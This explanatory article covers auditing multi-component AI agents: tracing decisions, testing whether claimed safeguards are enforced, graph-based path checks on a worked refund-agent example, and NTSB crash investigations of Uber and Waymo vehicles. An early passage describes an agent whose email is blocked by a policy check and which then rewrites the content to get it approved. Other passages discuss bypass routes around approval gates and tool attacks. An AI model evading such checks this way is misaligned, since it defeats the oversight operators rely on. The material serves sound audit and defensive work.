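# Auditing compound and agentic AI systems: tracing decisions across components and testing claimed controls

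## What an auditor examines in a system of many components

An audit of an AI system uses evidence to establish what the system did and whether it followed its operator's rules. For a single model that takes a question and returns an answer, the evidence is mostly inputs and outputs. But many AI products now consist of several models, databases, tools, rules and people joined by ordinary software, and all of them can affect a single decision. The auditor of such a product traces how the system reached a decision or action, and tests whether the safeguards that the organisation claims have any effect in the current system.

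*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts with an ordinary office case. A company's AI system reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of an employee. A day later, the recipient complains that the email revealed details the company should have withheld. The complaint raises the questions of what happened, whether the system broke a rule, and who or what was responsible.

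None of these questions has an obvious answer. The database may have returned more than the task needed, the model may have copied a field it should have left out, or the employee may have approved the draft without reading it. If the log shows only the query and the send, it fits both a clean run and one that Nian and colleagues describe, in which the system first tried to send a different email, a policy check blocked it, the system changed the content, and a person approved the second attempt. An auditor who cannot tell which of these happened cannot say whether the system obeyed the policy or evaded it.

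An auditor has to determine whether a particular claim is true, or what happened in a particular event, with evidence that would stand up to someone who disputes the result. This differs from the related work of monitoring, which alerts an operator when something happens in a running system, and model evaluation, which measures how a model tends to behave on a set of test tasks, usually before release.

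### The parts and the path between them

A compound AI system is one whose output depends on several interacting parts. According to Chen, Ye and Wang (2025), in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, the term first appeared in a post from Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research, a group at the University of California. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), a survey of ways to tune such systems, lists "multi-agent system" and "language model pipeline" among the labels that people use interchangeably with "compound AI system".

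Chen and colleagues write a compound system as f(L, C, D), where L is the set of language models, C is the set of other components and D is the design, which determines which part feeds which. The design is easy to overlook, but it often explains the outcome an auditor is investigating. Two companies can use the same drafting model, customer database and mail tool and still have very different systems if one checks the draft before sending it and the other checks it afterwards. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) divides the parts into models, tools such as databases and search indices, and deterministic algorithms, the ordinary code that dispatches requests, combines results and enforces constraints. An auditor also has to include people, because the employee who approves an email shapes the outcome as much as the model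 that wrote it.

An agent is a model placed in a loop in which it chooses a step, acts through tools and receives the result before choosing again. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, calls it "a decision-maker in a closed loop". To send an email, for example, the model produces a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and gives the recipient, subject and body as arguments. The harness, the software around the model, turns that request into an action. It also passes the model its inputs, stores state between steps and schedules work. Because the model cannot send the email itself, the request always passes through ordinary code, which can block it.

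Nowaczyk illustrates this with a hypothetical fleet of autonomous service vehicles. When an alert reports that one vehicle is overheating, a model suggests a cause and proposes a series of steps. A gateway checks the parameters of every tool call and runs a simulation before any command reaches the vehicle. A supervising component reduces the vehicle's power, a reversible step, only if the predicted risk exceeds a set limit. If any check fails, the vehicle receives no command and a human takes over the case. Even if the model is badly wrong about the cause, the damage stays small because the model cannot act on the vehicle without passing the gateway's checks.

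The decision path is the ordered chain of components, data and approvals from an input to an effect in the world. In the email case, it runs from the employee's request through the record query, the outside service, the draft and any approval to the send. The trace is the set of linked records that one run leaves of this path, showing which component did what, in what order and with which data. A trace is useful only to the extent that it contains the fields needed to answer the question and that nobody could have altered or invented it. If a needed field is missing, the correct verdict is "undecidable", which should not be taken as reassurance.

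### Four kinds of safeguard

Suppose the company answers the complaint by saying that its assistant cannot email anyone outside the firm without an employee's approval. This is a claimed control, a safeguard that an organisation says is in force and describes precisely enough to test. The outside email is the protected effect, the action that the control exists to prevent or make conditional. The auditor looks for the enforcement point, the place where the system itself blocks the action unless the condition is met. The system may not have one. Companies use the word "control" for at least four different things, which support very different claims.

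A policy document supports the claim that the organisation adopted a rule on a certain date, and perhaps that it told its staff. It is useful evidence of intent and gives the auditor a standard to test against, but it proves nothing about how the software behaves.

A claimed control may be an instruction in the prompt, the text that the harness gives the model with each task. If the trace preserves the prompt, the auditor can confirm that the model received the instruction. Repeated trials can show how often the model follows it, but only under the conditions of those trials. The model also rarely receives the instruction alone. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, a 2026 conference paper by Neumann and Singh, describes how a user's words reach a model together with stored preferences, developer instructions and platform rules, each with its own level of authority.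 When the model ignores a rule, it is therefore hard to tell which piece of text outweighed it.

A model-based filter is a second model that reads the draft and scores it, so that the harness can block a bad one. It supports a claim about the error rate on a stated kind of input. The auditor must test separately whether the harness acts on the score. Error rates need careful reading even for gates that mix content scanning with fixed rules. Nian and colleagues report on one of these, their own tool Aegis, which inspects each tool call before it runs and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set, wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, and added a median delay of only 8.3 milliseconds. Even if the attacks were a random sample, zero misses in 48 would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true miss rate of about 6%. A curated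 set is not a random sample, and Nian and colleagues say that independent replication would strengthen their case.

An auditor can say that a system "cannot" do something only if code enforces the limit. The harness rejects any outside email that lacks a matching approval, whatever the model has written, including in response to inputs nobody has thought to try. The auditor can rely on this only if they have examined the code that runs in production and no other route leads to the mail server.

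Controls enforced in code can check only a narrow range of rules. Code can compare an address with a list. It can also check what Nian and colleagues call a structural policy, such as a ban on external network calls after access to a certain class of data unless a sanitising step comes in between. But checking whether a paragraph would let a reader identify a customer requires interpreting its meaning, and their framework leaves rules of that sort as an open problem. So the company can enforce approval in code and still depend on a filter, or on the approver's attention, to prevent what the recipient complained about.

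### Testing the design and testing the operation

Financial auditors have long faced a similar problem, since a company's managers also make claims about their own controls. AICPA (2019), the professional body of American accountants, defines an audit of internal control over financial reporting as an audit of both "design and operating effectiveness". Auditors test whether a control could work as built and whether it did work over a period. Open Exam Prep's *4.2 Internal Control Design and Operating Effectiveness*, a study guide for accountancy candidates, describes the same division in reports on outside service providers, where a Type 1 report covers design at a single point in time and a Type 2 report covers design and operation over a stated period.

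For the design test of the email approval, the auditor reads the code and configuration, then submits an unapproved outside email in a test copy of the system and confirms that it is not sent. For the operating test, the auditor takes every outside email from the last quarter and matches each one to an earlier approval of the same text. The list of emails should come from the mail server, not the agent's own trace, because an email that bypassed the harness would be missing from the trace.

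Either test can pass while the other fails. An engineer may have switched off a well-built gate for two weeks during a migration. Or every email in the quarter may have an approval because staff were careful, although nothing in the code required one. A year without incidents is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard works. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the American standard for audits of internal control at public companies, similarly states that a material weakness "may exist even when financial statements are not materially misstated".

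The two tests also depend on each other. Nian and colleagues point out that an inspection before deployment can cover code and configuration but not the behaviour of an actual run. In the email case, it might reveal that the mail tool writes no structured log, that the record query has no place for an approval, and that nothing fixes the tool's version. These findings don't prove that a violation will occur, but the missing log largely determines whether an operating test will ever be possible, since nobody can recreate a record that the system never made. Under AS 2201, auditors should also consider recent changes in a company's controls when they plan their work, and an AI product can change a good deal in a quarter. If the supplier replaces the model in the second month, trials of how well the old model followed its instructions give little evidence about the third month.

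### Every route to the effect

In computer security, the condition that no other route may lead to the mail server is called complete mediation. It is the third of eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They call it the primary underpinning of a protection system when designers apply it systematically.

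They also say that the rule covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running, and that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. They are suspicious of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. The same requirements apply to the email agent. A queue that resends messages after a crash is a route to the mail server, and so is a maintenance script with its own password. An approval from the morning, reused after the agent has edited the text, is a remembered result that is out of date. Once the auditor has mapped the system as a graph, the test is whether any path still reaches the effect when the check is removed.

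Saltzer and Schroeder explain why operating tests cannot settle this. They argue that errors that open an unwanted access path do not show up in normal use, which seldom includes attempts to take such a path. A system can therefore have a year of clean records and still have one of these errors. They recommend keeping the mechanism small enough to inspect line by line. For a similar reason, they recommend that access depend on explicit permission. An error in a list of permitted email recipients tends to block a legitimate email, and somebody soon complains, whereas an error in a list of forbidden recipients tends to let an email through unnoticed. They offer the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and they admit that nobody knows how to build a system without flaws. An auditor who finds a breach of complete mediation should therefore ask whether the designers knew of the extra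 route and dealt with it some other way.

### Why testing each part alone falls short

A gate that covers every route can still let a bad decision through if the error began in an earlier component. Neumann and Singh use "cascade" for the way components along an AI supply chain feed into one another and produce cumulative effects. In their example, an employee tells a workplace mental health chatbot that they are feeling overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service uses this combined information to classify the case as a crisis, and the company's server passes a crisis plan to a language model, which writes a therapeutic reply to match. The employee's passing remark is now a high-priority case with a formal report on file.

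Every component here may well pass its own test. The database returned the right messages, the classifier gave a defensible answer for the text it received, and the language model followed the plan. Long chains are risky partly because small error rates compound. If five steps each go right 98% of the time, independently, all five go right in only about 90% of runs. Cascades are harder to reason about because their steps are not independent. A later component can amplify, dampen or cancel an earlier error, so component scores do not provide even a reliable lower bound.

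Testing the whole application from the outside has the opposite weakness. The tester sees the formal report appear but cannot tell which step or combination of steps produced it. Neumann and Singh argue that existing audits of language models mostly examine either the model or a single component, or the finished application, and neglect the interactions in between. Agents widen this gap because they may choose their tools during a run, so the chain under test may never recur in the same form. The argument is conceptual, with the chatbot as an illustration. Neumann and Singh ran no experiment and do not estimate how often cascades cause harm. They also accept that some components can still be separated and audited individually, so their argument supports adding tests of the connections while keeping the component tests.

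Those connections are hard to test because each company in the chain can usually see and control only the part it manages. Financial auditing partly addresses this problem with the "complementary user entity control", a control that a supplier's audit report assumes the customer performs. Open Exam Prep gives the example of a payroll processor whose report assumes that its client reviews payroll changes every month. If the client never did, a clean report on the processor does not make up for the missing review. A control is missing in the same way when a model supplier assumes its customers will filter the output and a customer assumes the supplier has already done so. The auditor has to write down what each party's assurance assumes about the others, and then check whether anybody does that work.

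## Mapping the paths in a worked example: a refund agent

In this constructed example, an online retailer runs a support system that answers customers and pays refunds. A retriever fetches the customer's order and the returns policy, and a planning model reads them with the customer's message and decides what to do. If it proposes a refund, a second model, the risk scorer, estimates the chance of fraud. A policy filter written in ordinary code then compares the amount with £200. It sends smaller refunds straight to the payment service and larger ones to an employee, who approves or refuses them. The retailer gives its auditor a diagram of these components and makes one claim, that "no refund above £200 is paid without human approval".

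### Making the claim testable

Most of the words in the claim can be read in more than one way. "Refund" could mean money returned to a card for a named order, or any money the system sends to a customer. The £200 could apply per payment, per order or per person. "Approval" could mean a decision about this refund, or one click on a batch of forty. If the auditor leaves these points open, the retailer can answer any bad result by saying it meant something else.

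So the two sides agree on a stricter version before testing starts: for every payment of more than £200 that the payment service sends to a customer, an authorised employee had already approved its recipient, order and amount, and no other payment used that approval. The protected effect is now any transfer of more than £200 to a customer, however the software labels it.

The new wording also determines which evidence the auditor needs. Payment records must include the recipient, order, amount, time and approval number, and approval records must include the same details plus the employee's name. If the approval records omit the amount, the auditor can't tell whether the employee approved £210 or £2,100, and the verdict for that payment is "undecidable".

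### Finding every component that can pay

A diagram shows only what its author remembered or intended. The auditor can get a more reliable list of paths by starting at the payment service and working backwards. The cloud platform's access policy lists every account, human or software, that is allowed to call the service. The store of passwords and keys has a similar list of the programs that can read the payment key. From the other end, the harness's configuration lists every tool the planning model can call. The auditor should export these lists personally or watch somebody do it, because a list typed up by the retailer has the same weakness as the diagram.

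The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes the *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026) for companies that run AI systems built from several services. The guidelines tell auditors to check an inventory of components against gateway configuration, service registries and deployment manifests as well as architecture documents. Deployment manifests are the files that tell the platform which programs to run, so they are less likely than architecture documents to omit a running program. The guidelines also ask auditors to confirm that each agent has its own narrowly scoped access token. Separate tokens would help here, because if every program shared one payment key, the permission list would show only one entry no matter how many programs used it.

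The access policy lists three accounts that can call the payment service. One belongs to the harness, which runs the policy filter and the approval step. Another belongs to a retry worker, a background program that resends jobs after a timeout. The third belongs to a goodwill-credit tool, which support managers requested so that the assistant could give customers a few pounds when a parcel was late. The diagram shows neither the worker nor the tool.

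### Drawing the graph

The auditor now draws a directed graph, with a node for each component and an arrow wherever one component can pass work to another. This requires reading the code of the two programs missing from the diagram.

The harness puts a refund job on the retry queue when any step times out, including the risk scorer, which runs before approval. The retry worker sends every job in the queue to the payment service under its own credential. The worker's programmer had assumed that only approved refunds could reach the queue. The goodwill-credit tool takes a customer and an amount from the planning model and pays that amount to the customer's card. The policy filter never checks these payments, because the harness applies it only to tool calls named "refund".

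All the routes to the payment service start with an input and pass through the planning model. After that they differ:

| Route | Steps after the planning model | Can it carry more than £200? | Does it pass the employee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large refund | Risk scorer, policy filter, employee, payment service | Yes | Yes |
| Small refund | Risk scorer, policy filter, payment service | No, the filter compares the amount | No |
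| Retry | Risk scorer, retry queue, retry worker, payment service | Yes | No |
| Goodwill credit | Goodwill-credit tool, payment service | Yes | No |

The agent receives documents from the retriever as well as the customer's message, and some of those documents may contain text that a customer wrote. The auditor therefore starts the search at every point where outside data enters.

### The vertex-cut test

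The approval step can enforce the claim only if removing it from the graph leaves no path from any input to the protected effect. In graph theory, a set of nodes whose removal cuts off every such path is called a vertex cut. A short program can test a set of gates by deleting them and following every remaining arrow from the inputs. In the refund system, deleting the approval step would still leave paths to the payment service through the retry worker and the goodwill-credit tool.

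*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that runs this search on workflow graphs extracted from four agent frameworks, the software libraries that developers use to assemble agents. The paper distinguishes the search from a weaker check for whether the graph contains a human step anywhere. The refund system passes the weaker check, as would any workflow with a human gate, even if the gate does not govern the action. When a check fails, the program prints an offending path. The auditor can give engineers the refund system's path in the same form: customer message, retriever, planning model, goodwill-credit tool, payment service.

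The small-refund route reaches the payment service without passing the employee, so a search that ignores conditions reports it as a violation. Agentproof treats every conditional branch as open, which avoids missed paths but causes false alarms. Xavier and colleagues have not measured how many. When testing large refunds, the auditor may delete the small-refund arrow, but only after reading the code that stops large refunds from taking that route. Suppose the filter sent a refund to an employee only when the amount was above £200 *and* the risk score was high. A £900 refund with a low score would then bypass the employee, so the arrow would have to stay.

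A set of gates can also pass the test without enforcing anything. For example, every route in the table runs through the planning model, so deleting it cuts them all. But a line in its prompt about the £200 limit would not stop a payment if the model did not follow it. The auditor therefore has to confirm separately that each gate blocks a payment that lacks approval.

### Moving the check into the payment service

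A single approval check in the payment service is the simpler way to get complete mediation. Adding separate checks to the retry worker and the goodwill-credit tool would leave the engineers with three to maintain, and the next tool that pays money would need a fourth. The payment service now rejects any transfer above £200 unless it finds an unused approval for the same recipient, order and amount. It marks the approval as used in the same database transaction that commits the payment, so a retry cannot reuse it.

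The auditor repeats the test with the payment service split into two nodes, the check and the transfer. The harness, the retry worker and the goodwill-credit tool all lead to the check, and only the check leads to the transfer. Deleting the check leaves no path to the transfer, so the new design passes.

It passes for the graph as drawn, but that graph still stops at the payment service, so the auditor has to ask who else has access to the card processor behind it. For example, finance staff may be able to issue refunds from the processor's website. A person makes those refunds, but the refunds leave no approval record and so violate the agreed statement.

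The approval records need their own vertex-cut test. If the harness's account can write to the approval table, the software that requests a payment can also create its approval. The protected effect in this second graph is a new approval record, and every path to it should pass through an employee's authenticated decision.

### Three refunds of £180

Suppose a customer asks for refunds on three items at £180 each. No payment is above £200, so the payment service pays all three, and the company refunds £540 without any employee seeing it. Each payment satisfies the agreed statement and the vertex-cut test still passes, but the managers who set the limit would probably regard this as a failure.

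The graph can't show the problem because it records which step can follow which, while the £540 is the total from three separate runs. Agentproof also has a small language for rules about the order of events, but none of its seven rule forms adds up amounts.

The claim needs a cumulative limit, for example that an employee must approve any payment that takes a customer's 30-day total above £200. The first £180 refund would go through, and the second would wait for approval because it would bring the total to £360. The retailer has to choose the period and decide what counts as one customer, since a person may have two accounts and one card. If all three requests arrive together, the service could read a total of zero for each before recording any of them, so it must read the total, decide and reserve the amount as one indivisible operation.

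### How far automatic graph checks go

An auditor can check a graph of this size by hand. For larger systems, the 2026 research on static checking, which analyses a workflow without running it, gives some idea of what software can find.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, collected 861 problem reports from 13 frameworks and classed 783 of them as faults in how developers had wired the workflow. About a quarter of these faults were visible in the shape of the graph. The rest depended on how steps behave, for example when two steps write to the same shared value at once. Their tool, APSIS, therefore labels nodes and arrows with this behaviour before searching for known error patterns.

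In a test on 135 faulty workflows and their repaired versions, APSIS caught 84% of the faults, and 91% of the workflows it flagged were faulty. Using only the patterns that depend on the graph's shape, it caught 50%. The frameworks' own validators accepted all 135 faulty workflows. Three language models given the same task caught 77% to 88% of the faults but also flagged 49% to 67% of the repaired workflows, so an auditor who asks a chatbot to review a workflow can expect many false alarms.

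Chen and colleagues also ran APSIS on more than 40 open-source projects and found 36 previously unknown bugs, all of which the maintainers confirmed or fixed. In one project, the workflow returned its final revision without sending it to the reviewer. In an NVIDIA toolkit, a router and an unconditional arrow both fired, so the workflow took both paths. The same mistake after the refund system's policy filter could send a large refund request to the employee and the payment service at the same time.

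Neither program would be enough for the refund audit. APSIS misses about one fault in six, and none of its twelve detectors runs the vertex-cut test for a chosen action. Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows they wrote themselves, ten of them without a human step. The test shows that Agentproof can detect a missing step, but it does not measure how often real systems lack one. In workflows built with LangGraph, one of the four frameworks, Agentproof identifies a human step by the word "human" in its name. It would mistake a step called "manager_signoff" for a model. A step called "human_readable_summary" would presumably count as a gate, which is the worse error because it lets a faulty system pass.

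The auditor also needs to read the rules that such a program enforces. Xavier and colleagues give a sample rule that requires approval *after* a software deployment. Under their definition of this rule type, the monitor reports a violation only if a second deployment starts before the approval arrives. A refund rule written the same way would accept an approval given after the refund had been paid.

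Both programs analyse the workflow that the developer built in the framework. Agentproof could find the goodwill route if somebody had listed the goodwill-credit tool as sensitive. It would miss the retry worker, a separate program outside the framework's graph that was found only through the permission list. Graph checks also add little when an agent chooses freely among its tools, because the graph then has an arrow from the model to every tool and any gate has to be inside or behind the tools.

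A path that software finds still needs to be validated. *AgentLens* (2026) describes a tool that searches agents for paths through weak components. It found 70 paths across five agents, and these led to 44 validated vulnerabilities. Goose had the most weak components but only 12 paths, while Aider had 19, so the number of weak components is a poor guide to the number of paths.

### What to read and what to try

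Code and configuration review can prove that the reviewed version has no ungated path, which no number of test payments can do. But it does not show whether that version is the one in production, or whether an account has inherited extra rights from a group. Reviewers can also easily miss what happens when a dependency fails. For example, one line in an error handler might make the payment service allow a transfer when the approval database does not respond.

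These questions need a live negative test, in which the auditor attempts the forbidden action and confirms that the system refuses it. With the retailer's permission, the auditor uses a test copy that has the production configuration, and makes these attempts:

- a £201 payment without approval, under each of the three accounts that can call the payment service
- a £201 payment with an approval that an earlier payment has used, then one with an approval for a different amount
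- a £201 payment without approval while the approval database is offline
- three refunds of £180, first one after another and then at the same moment

For each £201 attempt, the card processor's test records should contain no transfer, and the payment service's log should contain a refusal. Only one of the £180 refunds should go through. The auditor also sends a £201 payment with a valid approval, which should succeed. If it fails, the refusals may mean only that the test account was blocked. Trying three accounts is enough only if the permission list reviewed earlier has shown that there are no others.

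The Cloud Security Alliance guidelines call for both kinds of evidence. They ask auditors to verify that the operator runs static analysis on its orchestration logic, though their two example programs, kube-linter and tfsec, check container and cloud configuration rather than an agent's workflow. They also ask for simulations of agent misbehaviour to confirm that the operator can freeze or contain an agent. The retailer could satisfy the guidelines' section on agent boundaries and still have the faulty retry worker, because that section covers the roles, tokens and sandboxes of agents, and the retry worker is not an agent.

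### The Agent Audit scan

Reviewers can also scan the tools' code. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a scanner that treats the input to each tool function as untrusted and follows it through the function. The scanner reports a finding if the input reaches a dangerous operation, such as running code or querying a database, and gives the finding lower confidence if the function cleans the input first. It also searches configuration files for excessive permissions and exposed passwords. It found 40 of the 42 known vulnerabilities in the paper's own benchmark and raised six false alarms. It does not follow data from one function into another, so it could lose track of an amount that the goodwill-credit tool passes to a separate payment function.

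Nian and colleagues use a scan by this program as evidence about the state of public agent software. The scan covered six open-source projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent, and produced 617 findings, 269 of them rated critical. Tool functions that accept unvalidated input from the model accounted for 64% of all findings. The goodwill-credit tool has the same weakness because it pays whatever amount the model writes.

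The total needs discounting because only 134 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier, and because some of the six projects exist to run model-written code, so accepting the model's input is partly their purpose. The scan is also not independent evidence, since *Agent Audit* shares all three of its authors with *Auditable Agents*.

The scan is weaker still as evidence about auditability. Nian and colleagues accept that the findings measure security, but they argue that a system with unvalidated tool inputs cannot produce trustworthy records. This is plausible where bad input lets an attacker run code on the machine that holds the log. But the goodwill-credit tool could accept any amount and still log every call in full, so an auditor would easily find an overpayment. A tool could also validate its inputs perfectly and keep no log. The scan gives reviewers good reason to check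 what each tool accepts from the model, but it does not measure in how many of these projects an auditor could reconstruct a decision.

### When a change voids the test

Each test result applies to the system as it stood that day. Several ordinary changes can make it obsolete:

| Change | How it can void an earlier result | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model | It may use the goodwill-credit tool for large sums, or write amounts in a format that the policy filter misreads | Trials of the model's behaviour, and live tests of checks that read its output |
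| New prompt | It may drop an instruction that the old trials relied on | The same trials and live tests |
| New tool or permission | It may add a route to the payment service | Inventory, vertex-cut test, and a live test of the new route |
| Framework upgrade | The same wiring may run differently | Graph extraction and live tests |

A check in the payment service reduces this work. It examines the amount about to leave the account, so a new model or prompt cannot change the result as long as the service's code and permissions stay the same.

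Chen and colleagues note that framework behaviour drifts between releases. A change can also affect work already under way. In one bug they found, a project resumed saved runs from a checkpoint that belonged to a graph with a different structure. A refund that waits for approval over a weekend could similarly resume on Monday under new code, so the auditor should include pending cases when testing an update.

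The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) ask auditors to verify that significant changes trigger new or updated independent assessments. The guidelines for orchestrated services include prompt updates, connector updates and retry logic in their review of change control. But the passage on new assessments does not define a significant change, so the auditor and the retailer should agree on a list of these changes in advance. For the refund claim, the list should include at least any change to the access policy, the tool list or the payment service's code.

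The retailer could repeat the graph checks before every release because they run quickly. Agentproof's structural checks took about a tenth of a second on a graph of 5,000 nodes, and APSIS took a median of 0.7 seconds per workflow. The auditor records with each result the versions of the code, model, prompt and framework, the tool list, and the permission export. If somebody later disputes a payment, the auditor can compare that record with the system that made the payment and see whether the old test still applies.

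## A decision traced through a self-driving car

The refund agent was a constructed example, and its auditor could inspect every component. Accident investigators start with a real event of unknown cause and must reconstruct the decision path from what the machine recorded. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, did this for a fatal crash in which the path included perception, prediction, planning, braking and a human supervisor.

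On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own automated driving system. One employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out what each part of the car computed in the last six seconds before the impact.

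### From first detection to impact

The driving system worked in stages. Perception software combined readings from radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". Prediction software estimated where the object would go next. Planning software then chose a path and speed that would avoid it. The system stored the output of every stage, and the NTSB put these outputs on a single timeline that counts back from the impact:

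| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Label given to the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
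| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The system had detected the woman at a distance of about 350 feet, but it took another 4.4 seconds to recognise that the car was going to hit her. The delay came from how the prediction software used the labels.

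The software predicted each object's path from the object's likely goal and its tracking history, the list of places where the sensors had already seen it. The goal depended on the label. The software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the tracking history. A few seconds of positions would have shown an object moving sideways across the road, but the label never stayed the same long enough for the software to collect them.

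A consistent, correct label would have helped only partly, because Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians who intend to cross the road away from a crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing only from observed movement, and only while it kept labelling the person as a pedestrian.

### The brakes and the operator

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer round the woman, passing her on the right. By 1.2 seconds she was fully in the car's path, so that plan no longer worked. The system now registered an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently when there was no need. During the pause,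 the system was to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was to take over. The system did not alert the operator when the pause began.

After the pause, the system would brake hard only if braking within Uber's limits could still prevent the collision. It could not, so 0.2 seconds before impact the system sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was going 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

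Uber's braking limits suggest that removing the pause would not have prevented the crash. Braking could build up by only 5 metres per second cubed, so it would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach 7 metres per second squared, and the car had 1.2 seconds. By a rough calculation, braking immediately would have slowed the car by about 10 mph. That might have made a great difference to the woman, and the NTSB criticised the system for not braking when braking could only soften an impact. But most of the time available to avoid her had already passed while the prediction software kept starting over.

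The Volvo also had factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. Uber and Volvo told investigators that the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and that the brake module could not resolve competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. The factory braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors. Uber's car was also travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the top speed the NTSB gives for the pedestrian function. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, ran a more independent check on a closed course with a dummy and a bicycle. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. It is therefore fairly certain that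 the factory system would have made the crash less severe, but less certain that it would have prevented it.

The operator looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

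### Which safeguards the design could deliver

Uber relied on several safeguards, some written as rules and others assumed in the design. The last column of the table shows the result of the design test for each.

| Safeguard | What the system or company did | Could it work as built? |
|---|---|---|
| The car drives itself only on mapped routes | The software refused to engage anywhere else | Yes |
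| The operator takes over in an emergency | The operator could override the system at any moment, but nothing ensured that she was watching | Only with an attentive operator |
| Operators do not use phones | Uber had a written policy and a camera facing the operator | No, because neither could stop phone use |
| Uber's system brakes for hazards | It suppressed emergency braking for a second, then braked hard only if this would prevent the crash | Only if it recognised the hazard early |
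| The Volvo brakes by itself | Uber's system switched this function off | No |
| A second employee shares the monitoring | Uber moved to a single operator in autumn 2017 | No, because Uber had removed it |

Code fully enforced only one of these controls, the route limit. Most of the others ultimately depended on one person's attention, and Uber had little evidence about that attention. Its managers said they checked the inward-facing video at random, but they could not document how often. They caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy from April 2017 to February 2018, but that number is hard to interpret without a record of how many hours of video anybody watched. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of this operator before the crash. On the crash trip, she spent 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put her phone.

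The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, with Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. One could argue that Uber's failures should come first. The NTSB itself cites consistent research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation and get worse as it becomes more reliable. A design that needs a person to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving is therefore likely to fail at some point, whoever the operator is. Both sides accept the same timeline and disagree about how much a company may reasonably expect of an operator, so the trace can't settle the question.

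### Why no single log explained the crash

Each component's record, read on its own, supports a different and mostly reassuring account. The radar log shows a detection 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system reported no sensor failure during the trip. The prediction log shows paths that followed from the labels the prediction component received. The braking log shows that the braking system followed its specification. Volvo's driver-assistance module recorded nothing about its functions because they were off.

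According to the planning log, the system decided 3.6 seconds before impact to slow down for a right turn on its route. The car slowed from 44.8 to 40.5 mph before the alarm sounded, and someone looking only at the speed record could mistake this for a response to the woman.

The evidence about the operator had similar gaps. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its log showed no interaction for the last 19 minutes. The inward-facing camera recorded her gaze but did not capture the phone. Police obtained records from the streaming service showing that her account was playing a programme. In the forward-facing video, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, which suggests that nobody could have seen her much earlier. To test this, police returned to the road at the same hour with an officer in similar dark clothes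 holding a bicycle. The officer driving the test car could see the one with the bicycle from 637 feet away.

An auditor would also have learned little from the fleet's operating record about how the system handled a person crossing between junctions. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. A test car was the striking vehicle in only two of the fleet's 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, once hitting a bent bollard and once a parked car.

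### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

The more recent investigations concern cars with no operator inside. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, runs such cars, which can send a request for help to a person in a remote office. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights and stop arm showing. By December 2025, officials in Austin, Texas, had documented at least 19 cases of a Waymo car illegally passing such a bus.

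NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from March, describes an incident on 12 January in which a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car then sent a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

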